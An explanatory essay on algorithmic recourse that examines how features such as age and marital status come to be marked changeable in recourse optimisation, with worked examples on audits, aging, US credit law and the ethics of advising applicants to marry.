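# Which attributes can people be asked to change? Actionability and its ethics in algorithmic recourse

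## What recourse is and how a feature comes to be marked as changeable

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to turn a rejection by a fixed model into an approval by changing, in ways within their reach, the attributes that the model uses. These recorded attributes, called features, can include age, income and marital status. The idea applies wherever organisations rely on statistical models to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, an insurance policy or a public service.

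Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, gave recourse its first formal treatment in machine learning. They define it as the ability to change a model's decision by altering "actionable" input variables, which include income but not age or marital status. Nobody can get younger, but people do marry and divorce, so the exclusion of marital status must rest on something else, presumably a view about what a lender may properly suggest. Every system that gives recourse advice, and every audit that measures recourse, depends on someone having judged both what people can change and what they may properly be asked to change.

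### Three replies to a refused applicant

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a 28-year-old software engineer whose mortgage application the bank's model rejects. She wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do to get the loan in future. The bank could reply in three ways that are easy to confuse.

US law requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice stating the principal reason for the denial, for instance that their debts are too high. Ustun and colleagues note that such notices may contain nothing a person can act on. An applicant told only that their debts are too high still doesn't know how far the debts would have to fall, or whether lower debts alone would be enough.

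The bank might instead give a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to differ. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a loan that the model would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Such a statement can be true and informative even if nobody could make the change. "The model would have approved you at 45" is a sound counterfactual explanation for a woman of 28, and so is "the model would have approved a man with your record". The statement about a man would matter to someone who suspected discrimination, but it is useless as advice. The best-known method for producing counterfactual explanations, proposed by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell in 2017, does not restrict changes to actionable ones. As Ustun and colleagues point out, it can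 therefore output a change to an attribute the person cannot control.

Finally, the bank might recommend an action, meaning a set of changes to feature values that would reverse the decision. Karimi and colleagues stress that this requires more knowledge than explaining the decision, for which the bank needs to know only how the model's inputs relate to its output. To recommend an action, it must also know how the inputs affect one another in the world, because a rise in salary tends to raise savings too, and some features, such as a credit score, change only as a result of other changes.

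Recourse is a form of recommendation, and its scope is narrow in two other ways. First, it is meant to help a person get a better decision next time, which Huang and Grote distinguish from contestability, where the goal is to have a past decision revoked. An applicant whose file wrongly lists a default needs someone to correct the file, which is a matter of contestability. Second, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) emphasises that recourse usually starts only after someone else has settled what the person is trying to obtain, such as credit, admission or a job. Once the model and the goal are fixed, the main thing left to specify is which changes are open to the person.

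### The optimisation problem

Ustun and colleagues turn the search for a recommendation into a problem that a computer can solve. They describe each person by a list of feature values, *x*. They work with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and approve anyone whose total is zero or more. Approval is written *f*(*x*) = +1 and refusal *f*(*x*) = −1. An action *a* is a list of changes, one for each feature, and most of its entries will be zero. For a refused person the task is then to

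minimise cost(*a*; *x*)
subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*).

In words: among all the changes open to this person, find the cheapest one that would lead the model to approve.

The cost function gives each action a number meant to express how hard it is for the person. Ustun and colleagues require only that this number be zero for doing nothing and never decrease as a change gets larger. The action set *A*(*x*) contains all the changes that the designer or auditor treats as open to someone with features *x*. For each feature, it lists the amounts by which that feature may change. A feature is immutable when the only amount listed is zero.

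If the problem has a solution, the software returns the easiest action that works. It can also list several such actions in what the paper calls a flipset, a table of current and required values with entries such as cutting current debt from $3,250 to $1,000. If the problem has no solution, the software proves that the model offers this person no recourse. In the experiments, either result took less than a tenth of a second. The proof is an advantage over methods that only search for counterfactual explanations, because when a search fails, a better one might still have succeeded.

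But the certificate is only as accurate as *A*(*x*), which the model does not supply. Training data may show how often married and unmarried borrowers repaid, but not whether a lender may tell someone to marry. A person has to specify the action set. The paper's appendix does this in tables that mark every feature Y or N in a column headed "Mutable". For one dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues assume that people can change only their spending and payment patterns and their education, which can rise but not fall.

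### Facts and prohibitions in the same column

The paper distinguishes several kinds of feature that can obstruct recourse. Some, such as "age ≥ 50", are immutable. Others are conditionally immutable, meaning that they can change from certain values but not from others. For example, a person can earn a doctorate but cannot lose it. The paper says that a third kind, such as "married", "should not be considered actionable".

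That last phrase, that designers should not consider marriage actionable, is an instruction to designers, whereas calling a feature immutable or conditionally immutable describes what can happen and could be refuted by a single counterexample. Statistics on weddings would neither support the instruction nor count against it. It has to be justified by reasons about what lenders may ask of people, which may well be good but differ from the reasons for holding age constant.

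The mathematics doesn't distinguish between a change the designer thinks is impossible and one the designer thinks is improper to suggest. In both cases, the designer enters zero as the only permitted change. In the appendix table for the credit card data, "Married" and "Single" are marked N under "Mutable", as are the four age brackets below them, so anyone who saw only the table would conclude that marital status is as fixed as age.

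Other entries are harder to interpret. For a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, Ustun and colleagues mark unemployment and the number of people an applicant is liable for as changeable, but they hold home ownership and renting constant. For a separate dataset of 150,000 borrowers, they hold the number of dependents constant. The N beside "OwnsHouse" could reflect a guess that few refused borrowers can buy a house, while the N beside "NumberOfDependents" could reflect a view that lenders should not comment on family size. The paper uses the same letter for both and presents these choices as assumptions of the experiments, without arguing for each one.

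### "Actionable" as two conditions

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) calls a feature actionable if the individual can change it and it is, or should be, relevant to the decision. Age and race fail the first condition because job applicants can't change them. To illustrate the second, the paper describes a hiring tool that favoured applicants named Jared. A job seeker can legally change their name, but it has nothing to do with doing the job well.

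This reading adds a requirement of relevance to the formal definition. The optimisation problem has no term for relevance, so an action set that allowed people to rename themselves Jared would satisfy all its mathematical requirements. Ustun and colleagues come close to the idea elsewhere, when they separate features that are causally related to creditworthiness, such as income, from "ancillary" features open to manipulation, such as social media presence. But they present this as a use for their tools, not as part of what "actionable" means.

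The words "is, or should be" are ambiguous, as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano acknowledge. On a descriptive reading, a feature is relevant if changing it would change the model's output. Any feature with a nonzero weight can then qualify, including the name Jared, so the condition rules out almost nothing. On a normative reading, a feature is relevant if it ought to make a difference. This excludes the name, and it excludes race from bail decisions even where a model trained on historical data gives race weight. But it also makes the condition depend on what ought to count, which people disagree about.

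Marital status is a difficult case for both versions. A lender might argue that marriage is relevant in both senses because a household with two earners is more likely to repay. Someone could accept that argument and still think that a bank should not advise a customer to find a spouse. The two-condition reading addresses whether a feature may properly affect a decision, but not whether an institution may properly ask a person to change it.

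Whether someone is able to change a feature also depends on the person. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss current debt, savings accounts and retirement accounts, all of which the 2019 paper treats as actionable. An American with a large, high-interest student loan may never pay it down, and US law allows bankruptcy to discharge such debt only in very unusual circumstances. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open either kind of account. If each feature is marked with a single Y or N for the whole population, either mark will be wrong for some people.

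Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that programmers should not make this decision alone. Panels of affected people and experts from the humanities and social sciences would draw up the action sets, just as careful organisations consult before assembling training data. They concede that panels can err, and they decline to take a position on features such as gender, where a panel would need a way to settle disagreements. Still, to agree on an entry, a panel would at least have to say whether it was ruling out a change as impossible or as improper. The 2019 tables do not include this information.

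### Inherited lists

Technical work in 2026 still tends to take the list of unchangeable features as given. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a set of immutable features in one line of notation and requires every recommendation to leave them unchanged. It adopts the constraints of an earlier benchmark without modification and focuses on generating several realistic options for each person instead of one.

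That benchmark comes from *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024). On Adult, a standard dataset of US census records for predicting income, it makes race and sex immutable and allows age and education only to increase. It does not restrict changes to marital status. On the German credit data, it holds constant a column named "Personal status and sex", which combines marital status with sex. Marital status may be fixed there more because it shares a column with sex than because of any view about marriage. The benchmark also fixes the number of people a German applicant must support, which Ustun and colleagues had marked as changeable.

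Sabu and colleagues report that 100 per cent of their method's recommendations on Adult are actionable. The figure is correct, but it means only that every recommendation obeys the benchmark's list of changeable features. A recommendation to marry or divorce would also count as actionable, because the list includes marital status.

Another approach is to consult the affected person. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) ask people which features they can change and how hard each change would be before computing any recommendation. The action must lie in a personal set *F*ᵤ, which is a subset of a global set *F*. This meets the objection about student debt and savings accounts, since people can remove whatever is beyond their reach, but they cannot add anything to the global set. An applicant who is getting married next month cannot enter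 marriage if *F* omits it, and an applicant who finds the suggestion offensive has to remove it personally if *F* includes it. The person who compiles *F* therefore still makes the ethical judgement. Budde and colleagues describe early work as excluding "inappropriate" features and actions, such as reducing age and changing race, so "inappropriate" again covers both changes that are impossible and changes that nobody should propose.

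Experiments by Budde and colleagues indicate how much the number of actionable features matters. Their artificial loan data had seven features, of which four (income, savings, loan duration and loan amount) were globally actionable. Education was not, although the 2019 paper had allowed it to rise. Using the same model throughout, an exhaustive search found a working recommendation for 96 per cent of refused applicants when all four features were available, 80 per cent with three, 54 per cent with two and 22 per cent with one. The features each simulated applicant could change were chosen at random, so these percentages do not reflect the circumstances of real borrowers. The search also accepted only realistic combinations of features; without that rule, the percentages were higher but declined in a similar way.

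### When a linear model guarantees recourse

Ustun and colleagues prove three short results on whether everyone has recourse under a linear classifier. In all three, they take the labels "actionable" and "immutable" as given.

Remark 1 states that a linear classifier provides recourse to everyone if it uses only actionable features and does not give everybody the same decision. Since such a classifier approves somebody, there is at least one approved profile *x*′. A refused person with features *x* can reach that profile by taking the action *a* = *x*′ − *x*. This argument uses a strong sense of "actionable", that a person can change each feature from its current value to any other. It does not guarantee recourse to someone who can raise their income slightly but not to the level in *x*′.

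If features have no upper or lower limits, a single actionable feature is enough for recourse (Remark 2). Write the person's current total as *w*·*x*, a negative number, and suppose that the actionable feature has a positive weight *w*ⱼ. Raising that feature by more than −*w*·*x*/*w*ⱼ lifts the total above zero, whatever values the other features have. If the weight is negative, the person lowers the feature instead. Hardly any real feature is unlimited, so the result is mainly useful for showing how much depends on the limits a designer sets. Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits, so that an audit does not declare recourse impossible because someone guessed too low. The model may then appear to offer recourse that requires absurd changes, such as a rise in income from $50,000 to $1 million, but an informative cost function will expose these.

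Remark 3 covers the realistic case, in which all features have limits. A linear classifier with even one immutable feature may then deny recourse to some people. The proof constructs a case with *d* yes-or-no features that anyone can change, each worth one point, and one immutable yes-or-no feature with a weight *α* below −1. Approval takes *d* points. A person with a "yes" on the immutable feature can turn everything else to "yes" and still have only *d* + *α* points, which is too few. Ustun and colleagues also describe data for which the most accurate classifier possible permanently refuses anyone who lacks one particular immutable feature, so greater accuracy does not guarantee recourse.

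They suggest turning Remark 1 into a screening question for impact assessments: can a person affected by the model alter all of its features? A model that uses only income and marital status might pass if "can" refers to ability, but it would fail if "can" means that the lender may properly ask for the change.

### Auditing recourse, with a worked example

A recourse audit tests how many people, or which groups, can reverse a model's decision and at what cost. In the procedure of Ustun and colleagues, the auditor takes a sample of people whom the model refuses, solves the optimisation problem for each of them, and reports the share who have a solution along with the distribution of costs. For audits they propose a cost function based on percentiles:

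cost = the largest value, over all actionable features *j*, of |*Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ) − *Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)|,

where *Q*ⱼ(*v*) is the share of the population whose value of feature *j* is at most *v*. A cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles, and that no easier route exists.

This measure suits income but gives odd results for marriage. If unmarried is coded as 0 and married as 1, and 60 per cent of the population is married, then getting married counts as a shift of 60 percentiles. The shift would be smaller if marriage were rarer. Its size depends on how common marriage is and has no connection with what marrying involves for the person.

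Audit results can change with either the model or the action set. On the credit card data, the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39 as Ustun and colleagues strengthened a training penalty that reduces the number of features the model uses. To find out how much recourse depends on a given feature, they recommend running the audit once with that feature immutable and once with it actionable.

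A small invented model makes the effect easy to follow. A lender computes

score = income band + 2 if married − 4

and approves applicants who score 0 or more. An unmarried applicant in income band 2 scores −2 and receives a refusal. Through extra work this applicant could reach band 3, and no higher.

| Highest band within reach | Marriage in the action set? | Best attainable score | Recourse? | Cheapest action that works |
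|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | −1 | No | None |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | Yes | Marry |
| 4 | No | 0 | Yes | Move up two income bands |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | Yes | Marry, or move up two bands, whichever costs less |

With band 3 as the limit, the applicant has recourse only if the auditor counts marriage as changeable. The advice is then to marry, since marriage by itself brings the score to exactly 0. An audit of 100 people in this position would therefore find that all of them can reverse the decision or that none can, depending on how the auditor treats marriage, even though the lender's weights stay the same. An auditor who left marriage out but believed that people in band 2 could reach band 4 would also find recourse for all 100, so a mistaken guess about earnings can hide a lack of recourse or make one appear, just as the decision about marriage can.

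The example also shows why Remark 1 needs the strong sense of "actionable". An unmarried applicant in band 0 who can climb only one band can score at most 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, even with marriage in the action set. This applicant cannot gain approval, even though both features can change and the model approves many other people.

A designer uneasy about recommending marriage might prefer to keep it in the action set and give it a high cost. This works if the applicant can reach income band 4. If each income band costs 1 and marriage costs 5, the software will recommend rising two bands, at a cost of 2. But if the applicant can rise no higher than band 3, marrying is the only change that secures approval by itself. Because the software selects the lowest-cost action that secures approval, it will recommend marriage whatever finite cost the designer assigns.

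## Age: a feature nobody can choose to change, yet which changes by itself

Age is the usual example of an immutable feature, but a refused applicant who is 28 will turn 29 within a year. If the lender's model gives more points to older applicants, that birthday brings the applicant closer to approval. A designer therefore has to decide how the action set should treat a feature that applicants can't control but that changes with time.

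### Three ways to code age

Ustun and colleagues keep age fixed in all their experiments. This prevents advice to get younger, but it also leaves no way to represent waiting. In their optimisation problem, a person who does nothing keeps the same feature values, at a cost of zero, and so receives the same refusal.

A designer can instead let age rise but not fall. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) mentions this constraint alongside the fixed coding. If the highest age in the data is 87, a person of 28 has 59 possible increases. The software treats these like increases in savings and picks whichever change reverses the decision with the least effort. It may combine the applicant's age in ten years with today's income and debts. It may also recommend a degree without adding the years of study to the applicant's age.

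The remaining approach adds *τ* years to a person's age whenever an action takes *τ* years. De Toni and colleagues use this coding in their diagram of a loan applicant, where income and the ratio of debt to income are actionable and age is not, but all three take new values at each time step. They add that age can alter what an action achieves, since a degree taken later in life may be a heavier financial burden and raise salary by less.

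A hypothetical example shows how aging affects advice. A lender adds an applicant's savings, in thousands of dollars, to their age, subtracts 40, and approves anyone who scores 0 or more. A 28-year-old applicant with $6,000 in savings scores 6 + 28 − 40 = −6. She can save $2,000 a year.

| Coding of age | Advice | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Save another $6,000 | She plans for three years but would qualify after two |
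| Upward only | Save another $6,000, or be 34, or mix the two | The choice depends on the price the designer puts on a year |
| Passing with time | Save another $4,000 over two years | She scores 10 + 30 − 40 = 0 and qualifies |

For this applicant, treating age as fixed only makes the advice too demanding. The error is more serious if a model subtracts points for age. Suppose another lender subtracts one point per year of age, and a 58-year-old man who also saves $2,000 a year falls six points short. With age fixed, the advice is again to save $6,000. Three years later he has the money but has lost three points for age, so the lender refuses him again. His score rises by only one point a year, so he needs six years and $12,000.

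### Does waiting count as recourse?

When a recourse tool allows age to rise but not fall, it can end up advising people only to grow older. In 2023, Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues introduced FACTS in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*. This audit tool applies one action to a whole group and counts how many unfavourable decisions it reverses. They tried it on a model that predicts income from US census records, with settings that let age rise but not fall. For saleswomen aged 41 to 50 to whom the model had given the unfavourable prediction, the tool listed "make age 50 to 90" as an action. It reversed the prediction for 6.94 per cent of them, or about one woman in fourteen.

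Becoming a manager also had an effectiveness of 6.94 per cent, as did becoming a manager and passing 50 together. The model adds separate contributions from age and occupation, so the combination must work for every woman for whom either change works alone. The same few women therefore account for all three figures, and growing older does not help the rest of the group.

Kavouras and colleagues discourage changes of age by giving them a weight of 10 in the cost function, compared with 4 for occupation. But they treat age as a set of categories, so the cost is the same for a woman of 42, who must wait nine years to reach 51, as for a woman of 50, who must wait one. They also intend actions on whole groups to represent measures that an outside body could pay for, such as a training programme, but no such measure can change a person's age.

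The entry did not affect the test that put this group at the top of the tool's ranking, which looked for an action that works for at least 30 per cent of each sex. Becoming a manager worked for 39.74 per cent of the men, while no action on the women's list came close to 30 per cent. But FACTS can also compare how many sufficiently effective actions each sex has. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the women's list would contain seven, five of which require them to be over 50.

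There is a case for counting waiting as recourse. It reverses the decision, it requires no skill or money up front, and a person who knows the model would approve them at 32 can plan around that date. But Ustun and colleagues value recourse because it gives people agency over a model's predictions, and someone who waits does not exercise that agency.

Suppose a lender approves everyone over 50 and nobody else. None of the refused applicants has recourse if the auditor treats age as fixed, but all of them do if age can increase. The lender could then advertise recourse for everyone it refuses, even though no applicant can influence the decision. It seems better to exclude waiting from the recourse figure and tell applicants separately when the model would approve them.

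That date should come with an estimate of how the delay would affect the person. A 28-year-old who cannot get a mortgage until 32 may pay four more years of rent, and at 75 the same wait may make the loan useless. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) argues for including time in the cost of recourse generally. According to the thesis, which draws on partly simulated data, some changes look much less feasible once time is counted, and recommendations that ignore time may widen inequalities for disadvantaged groups.

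### What happens to advice while people follow it

Age is only one of the things that change between a refusal and the next application. De Toni and colleagues describe a woman who is advised to get a degree. By the time she graduates, prices, wages and her own circumstances have changed, and the degree may no longer be enough. Calculating a new recommendation then doesn't solve the problem, because conditions can change again while she acts on it.

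Their mathematical results show when this matters. If the averages and fluctuations in people's features stay stable over time and the model stays fixed, the best action for a given type of person remains the best one later. If there is a trend, the required action can change with the date. A safety margin, such as telling someone to raise their income by $1,000 when $100 would do, helps only up to a point, because for any fixed margin, some trend and some delay will make it too small. Nobody can calculate the ideal action for a particular individual in advance unless the future contains no randomness.

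De Toni and colleagues then simulated the problem by adding trends to loan data. They compared three existing methods, each with two safety margins, against their own method, which forecasts how features will change. At step 50 of the simulation, the existing methods' recommendations worked for 78 to 92 per cent of people. This fell to 39 to 65 per cent at step 60 and 7 to 39 per cent at step 100. The forecasting method's recommendations still worked for 72 per cent of people at step 100, although its results varied widely between runs. It recommended changes to income, the feature with a trend, whereas the other methods tended to leave income alone.

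A bank can't use these numbers to estimate how soon its own advice will be out of date, because the researchers chose the trends and a step has no fixed length in months. Forecasting also didn't always perform best. On data about criminal defendants, one existing method did better at step 100, by 87 per cent to 78, because the forecast had underestimated the trend. De Toni and colleagues note that banks' records of people who reapply would allow a more realistic test, but that banks rarely share them.

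Other applicants can also make advice go out of date. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) simulates a lender that can make only a limited number of loans and gives them to the highest scorers. The score needed for approval is therefore that of the lowest-scoring successful applicant. It rises as refused applicants improve their scores and as strong newcomers arrive. Across nine versions of the simulation, each lasting 50 steps, people who followed the system's recommendations could seldom rely on getting the loan.

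Waiting is also less likely to help when applicants are ranked against each other. If each year of age earns the same number of points, all refused applicants gain equally as they get older and none overtakes another. A person moves up only if those ahead receive loans and leave faster than strong new applicants join. Unless the pass mark is fixed, telling someone "the model would approve you at 32" therefore involves guessing who else will apply.

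### How age can block recourse without appearing in the advice

When a model uses age and the action set fixes it, changes to the applicant's other features have to make up the whole shortfall in the score, including any points missing because of age. A young applicant who gets few points for age may therefore need much larger changes to other features, yet the resulting list will mention only debts, income and payments.

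Ustun and colleagues studied a case in which the training data made this worse. Young adults often lack the credit history to qualify for loans, so lenders have few records of how they repay with which to train the next model. To simulate this, the researchers used the Give Me Some Credit dataset of 150,000 borrowers. They trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same people minus the 14,380 under 35. They set each model's threshold to approve 10 per cent of people, and audited both models with the same action set and cost function.

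For young adults, the median cost of recourse, measured in percentile shifts, was 0.14 under the model trained on everyone and 0.66 under the model trained without them. The gap was smaller in other age groups. One 28-year-old had four alternative sets of changes under the model trained on everyone and one under the other model.

The published weights suggest that this happened because leaving the under-35s out of the training data raised the weight on each year of age from 0.038 to 0.049 and reduced the weights on several kinds of late payment. Having one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late made up for about 13 years of age in the model trained on everyone, but 7 in the model trained without the under-35s.

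A 28-year-old who is identical in every other respect to a 48-year-old who only just qualifies would need roughly $21,000 more income a month to qualify through income alone under the first model, and $27,000 more under the second. The action set caps monthly income at $23,000, so no permitted rise in income could be enough under the second model. The younger person's age then rules out qualifying through income alone, even though the action set allows income to change, and a list of recommended changes would not show this.

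The figure of 0.14 calls for some caution, though, because both models score people more favorably for having been 60 to 89 days late with a payment. The effect is much stronger in the model trained on everyone, whose suggestions for the 28-year-old include going from zero such late payments to one. Some of the easy recourse that young adults lost may therefore have been advice that no lender would give, and the results do not show how much.

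Ordinary accuracy checks would not have exposed the problem, because the model trained without young adults scored slightly higher than the other model when each was tested on data with the same age range as its training data. The scores were 0.710 and 0.693 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks borrowers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Must a model that uses age leave another route open?

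Ustun and colleagues propose a limit on using age to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that if a model uses age and criminal history, defendants predicted to reoffend should be able to reverse the prediction by "clearing their criminal history". Otherwise, the model would predict that some people will reoffend solely because of their age.

The reasoning is sound for a model whose only features are age and criminal record. If it still rates a 20-year-old with a clean record as high risk, only age can explain the rating. With more features the inference weakens, because the prediction might depend on age and unemployment together.

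A model can also meet the requirement and still label two defendants with the same record differently because of their age. Suppose a model gives 3 points to anyone under 25 and 2 points for each conviction, and labels people high risk at 4 points. A 20-year-old with no convictions has 3 points and is low risk, so age alone is not sufficient for a bad prediction and the model passes. But a 20-year-old with one conviction has 5 points and is high risk, while a 45-year-old with one conviction has 2 points and is low risk.

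The proposal also gives the 20-year-old little to do. Nobody can undo a conviction, and the defendant has little control over whether the law will clear one from the record. The proposal is more useful for checking what a prediction is based on than for promising recourse. The defendant's score will fall to 2 at age 25, but a court deciding on bail this week can't wait five years, and the defendant might spend part of that time in custody because of the prediction.

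### Age in US credit law

US law lets lenders use age in some circumstances even though no applicant can change it. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from considering age unless an exception applies (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*). One exception covers credit scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Such a system may use age to predict repayment, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them.

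Elderly here means 62 or over. If a system awards points by age group, applicants of 62 and over must get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. The outcome for the 58-year-old man in the earlier example would therefore be different in the United States. Once he turned 62, a lender would have to stop subtracting points for his age and treat him as well as its most favoured younger applicants, so waiting four years would help him more than saving for six.

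Young adults have no equivalent protection. Both models in the experiment on Give Me Some Credit award more points with every year of age, so they never put people over 62 at a disadvantage for their age, and a 28-year-old may lawfully score lower than a 48-year-old with the same finances. Whether a model trained without anyone under 35 would qualify as statistically sound is a separate question. The commentary allows a lender to use a separate scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger, built from whatever best predicts repayment at that age. This might help, but it would still require enough data about young borrowers.

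The rule is stricter when lenders use judgement instead of a qualifying scoring system. A loan officer may not reject someone for being 60, but may consider how age affects other facts, such as whether income will last until the loan ends. In the commentary's example, an elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5 per cent down, but might qualify with a larger down payment or a shorter term. The applicant can therefore change the loan they request, even though their age contributed to the refusal.

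The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and the new version took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. The summary of changes in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* does not list the age rule, but it does list the removal of the "effects test", under which a neutral criterion could count as discriminatory because of its results. A lender that favours long credit histories will disadvantage young people, who have had less time to build them. Under the amended regulation, this counts as discrimination only if the lender intended the criterion to stand in for age.

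When a credit score uses age, Section 1002.6 does not require that applicants have another route to approval. A statistically sound model may refuse a 22-year-old whose income, debts and payments are already as good as the action set allows.

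## Marital status: changeable, but should anyone suggest it?

People can choose to marry or divorce, so the reasons for keeping age out of an action set do not apply to marital status. Ustun and colleagues nevertheless bar it from recommendations and give no reason. There are several possible reasons. Marriage needs another person's consent, it is a private matter, and a lender arguably should not raise it. Suggesting marriage also means accepting a rule that may be unjust, and marrying may raise an applicant's score without making them better able to repay. These reasons rule out different things, and some are objections to the model more than to the advice.

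### Another person has to agree

An applicant can decide alone to save more, but marrying requires another person's agreement. The action set cannot represent this difference. An applicant who is engaged and one who has no partner both have a 0 in the marriage column, and both could in principle change it to 1.

The need for another person's consent can't be the whole explanation, because researchers allow other changes that require it. Ustun and colleagues give sample recommendations for a woman and a man in the German credit data whom their model rated as similar risks. Both sets include finding a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant does not. One of the man's options also requires him to find a job, which depends on an employer hiring him. The need for consent also doesn't explain why divorce is excluded in places where one spouse can end a marriage without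 the other's agreement.

The cost function measures how hard an action is for the applicant but not how it affects other people. A guarantor takes on a single debt on stated terms, whereas marriage changes the legal position of a partner who didn't apply for the loan, and does so for years. Divorce affects both spouses and any children. *The Price of Exit* (2022), an article on the law of ending relationships, includes among the legal burdens the expense of the proceedings, possible ongoing financial obligations, and the risk of losing control over children or assets. Payments to a former spouse could also leave an applicant with less money to repay the loan.

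### Private life and the lender's role

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano base part of their case for recourse on human dignity, which Kantian philosophers connect with the capacity to choose one's own goals and direct one's own life. For many people marriage is one of those goals, and a loan is at most a means to them. Advising someone to marry to get a loan treats marriage as a means to the loan. This explains why marriage seems different from finding a guarantor, and the same reasoning applies equally to divorce, having a child and changing religion.

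A designer who excludes features because they matter to people's identity is deciding for everyone which ones matter most. It is hard to know where to stop excluding features, because people differ in what they value. A farmer may see a piece of land as central to who they are, while someone who marries for health insurance may attach little importance to being married.

The argument from identity is also stronger against pressing people to marry than against telling them that the model favours married people. Someone could ignore that information, but a person who badly needs money may not feel free to ignore a lender's suggestion to marry. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano warn that proposing an overly burdensome remedy implies that those who don't take it have only themselves to blame. They give the example of a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only remedy is risky surgery. An unmarried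 applicant might likewise come to blame the refusal on their own decision to stay single.

A separate objection is about who gives the advice. A sister may ask a couple whether they have thought of marrying before they buy a house, and an accountant may explain how marriage would affect their taxes. A lender deals with an applicant over a debt, so it has grounds to discuss income, spending and the size of the loan, but little reason to discuss the applicant's romantic relationships. If this is right, the same feature could belong in one adviser's action set and not in another's. For example, a mortgage lender can reasonably suggest a cheaper house in another district, but a phone company would be overstepping if it told a customer to move to a better postcode.

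This objection is weaker when the applicant asks whether anything else would have changed the decision. If marriage would have, telling her so is not an intrusion. The lender's limited role is therefore a much stronger reason not to volunteer the suggestion than to withhold the fact when she asks.

### Unjust rules and misleading scores

A lender that advises marriage treats its preference for married applicants as settled and expects the applicant to adapt. If the preference is unjust, the lender should change instead. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss an African-American job seeker who changes their name so that employers will take their CV seriously, and a woman who removes signs of her gender from academic applications. They think such tactics may be justified when the selection process is blatantly unfair. But an employer who recommended either tactic would be admitting to discrimination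 and asking its victims to deal with it. People may sensibly adapt to an unfair rule, but the institution that applies it has no right to suggest that they do.

Whether this objection applies to marriage depends on whether favouring married borrowers is unjust. A lender would say it isn't, pointing to households with two earners. If the objection does apply, removing marriage from the advice doesn't answer it, because the lender still favours married borrowers.

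The remaining reason is that an action can reverse the model's prediction without improving the applicant's ability to repay. Ustun and colleagues distinguish the prediction from what actually happens to the loan. If an applicant is likely to default, such an action may harm them by getting them a loan they cannot afford.

An invented example shows how marriage could have this effect. Suppose that 2 per cent of borrowers with stable jobs default and 12 per cent of those with unstable jobs do, whether or not they are married. Of married borrowers, 80 per cent have stable jobs; of unmarried borrowers, 40 per cent do. The default rates are then

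married: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%
unmarried: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%.

If a model's inputs include marital status but not job security, its estimate of an applicant's risk halves when they marry. For an unmarried applicant with an unstable job, marriage lowers the estimate from 8 to 4 per cent, but the actual risk stays at 12 per cent.

Ustun and colleagues suggest keeping only the actions that are likely to improve the true outcome too. This filter would remove marriage in this example, along with many actions unrelated to private life, possibly including a recommendation in their German sample to have a telephone. But it would keep marriage wherever marrying brought a second income into the household. In that case the income, rather than the marriage, helps with repayment, and the lender could count it by inviting the partner to apply jointly.

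The table applies the five reasons to marriage, divorce and three other personal changes.

| Reason against suggesting it | Marriage | Divorce | Having a child | Changing religion | Moving house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else must agree | Yes | Depends on the law | Usually | Sometimes | Often, such as a landlord or partner |
| Private life and identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some people |
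| Outside the lender's role | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for a mortgage lender |
| Accepts an unjust rule | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, in ordinary lending | If the postcode stands in for race |
| Score may improve without better repayment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless housing costs fall |

The case against suggesting a change of religion is strong, even though many people could convert without anyone's permission. Moving house is the easiest of the five to defend, at least when a mortgage lender suggests it to reduce the size of the loan. The objections also stop applying under different conditions. Consent is no longer an obstacle once a couple is engaged, and evidence about repayment could remove the last objection, but neither would make an unjust rule acceptable.

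### An applicant who already plans to marry

Suppose an applicant is getting married in three months and wants to borrow $10,000. A lender that favours married people refuses her today but would lend to her after the wedding at 10 per cent a year. Another lender offers her the money now at 20 per cent. If the first lender omits marriage from its advice, she may take the second offer. If she does, and repays nothing until the end of the year, the omission costs her an extra $1,000 in interest.

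She could fairly complain that the designer was paternalistic in deciding for her that marrying in response to a refusal was unthinkable, when she had already thought of marrying for other reasons. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's own account of recourse supports her. They argue that people can plan only if they know what it would take to get a better decision, and that those who live under a constraint should be able to understand it. They also would not want programmers alone to judge the proper place of money in a marriage.

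The complaint justifies telling her about the rule, but not recommending marriage to every unmarried applicant, including the recently widowed and people whose partners don't want to marry. It also doesn't justify recommending divorce when a model favours single people.

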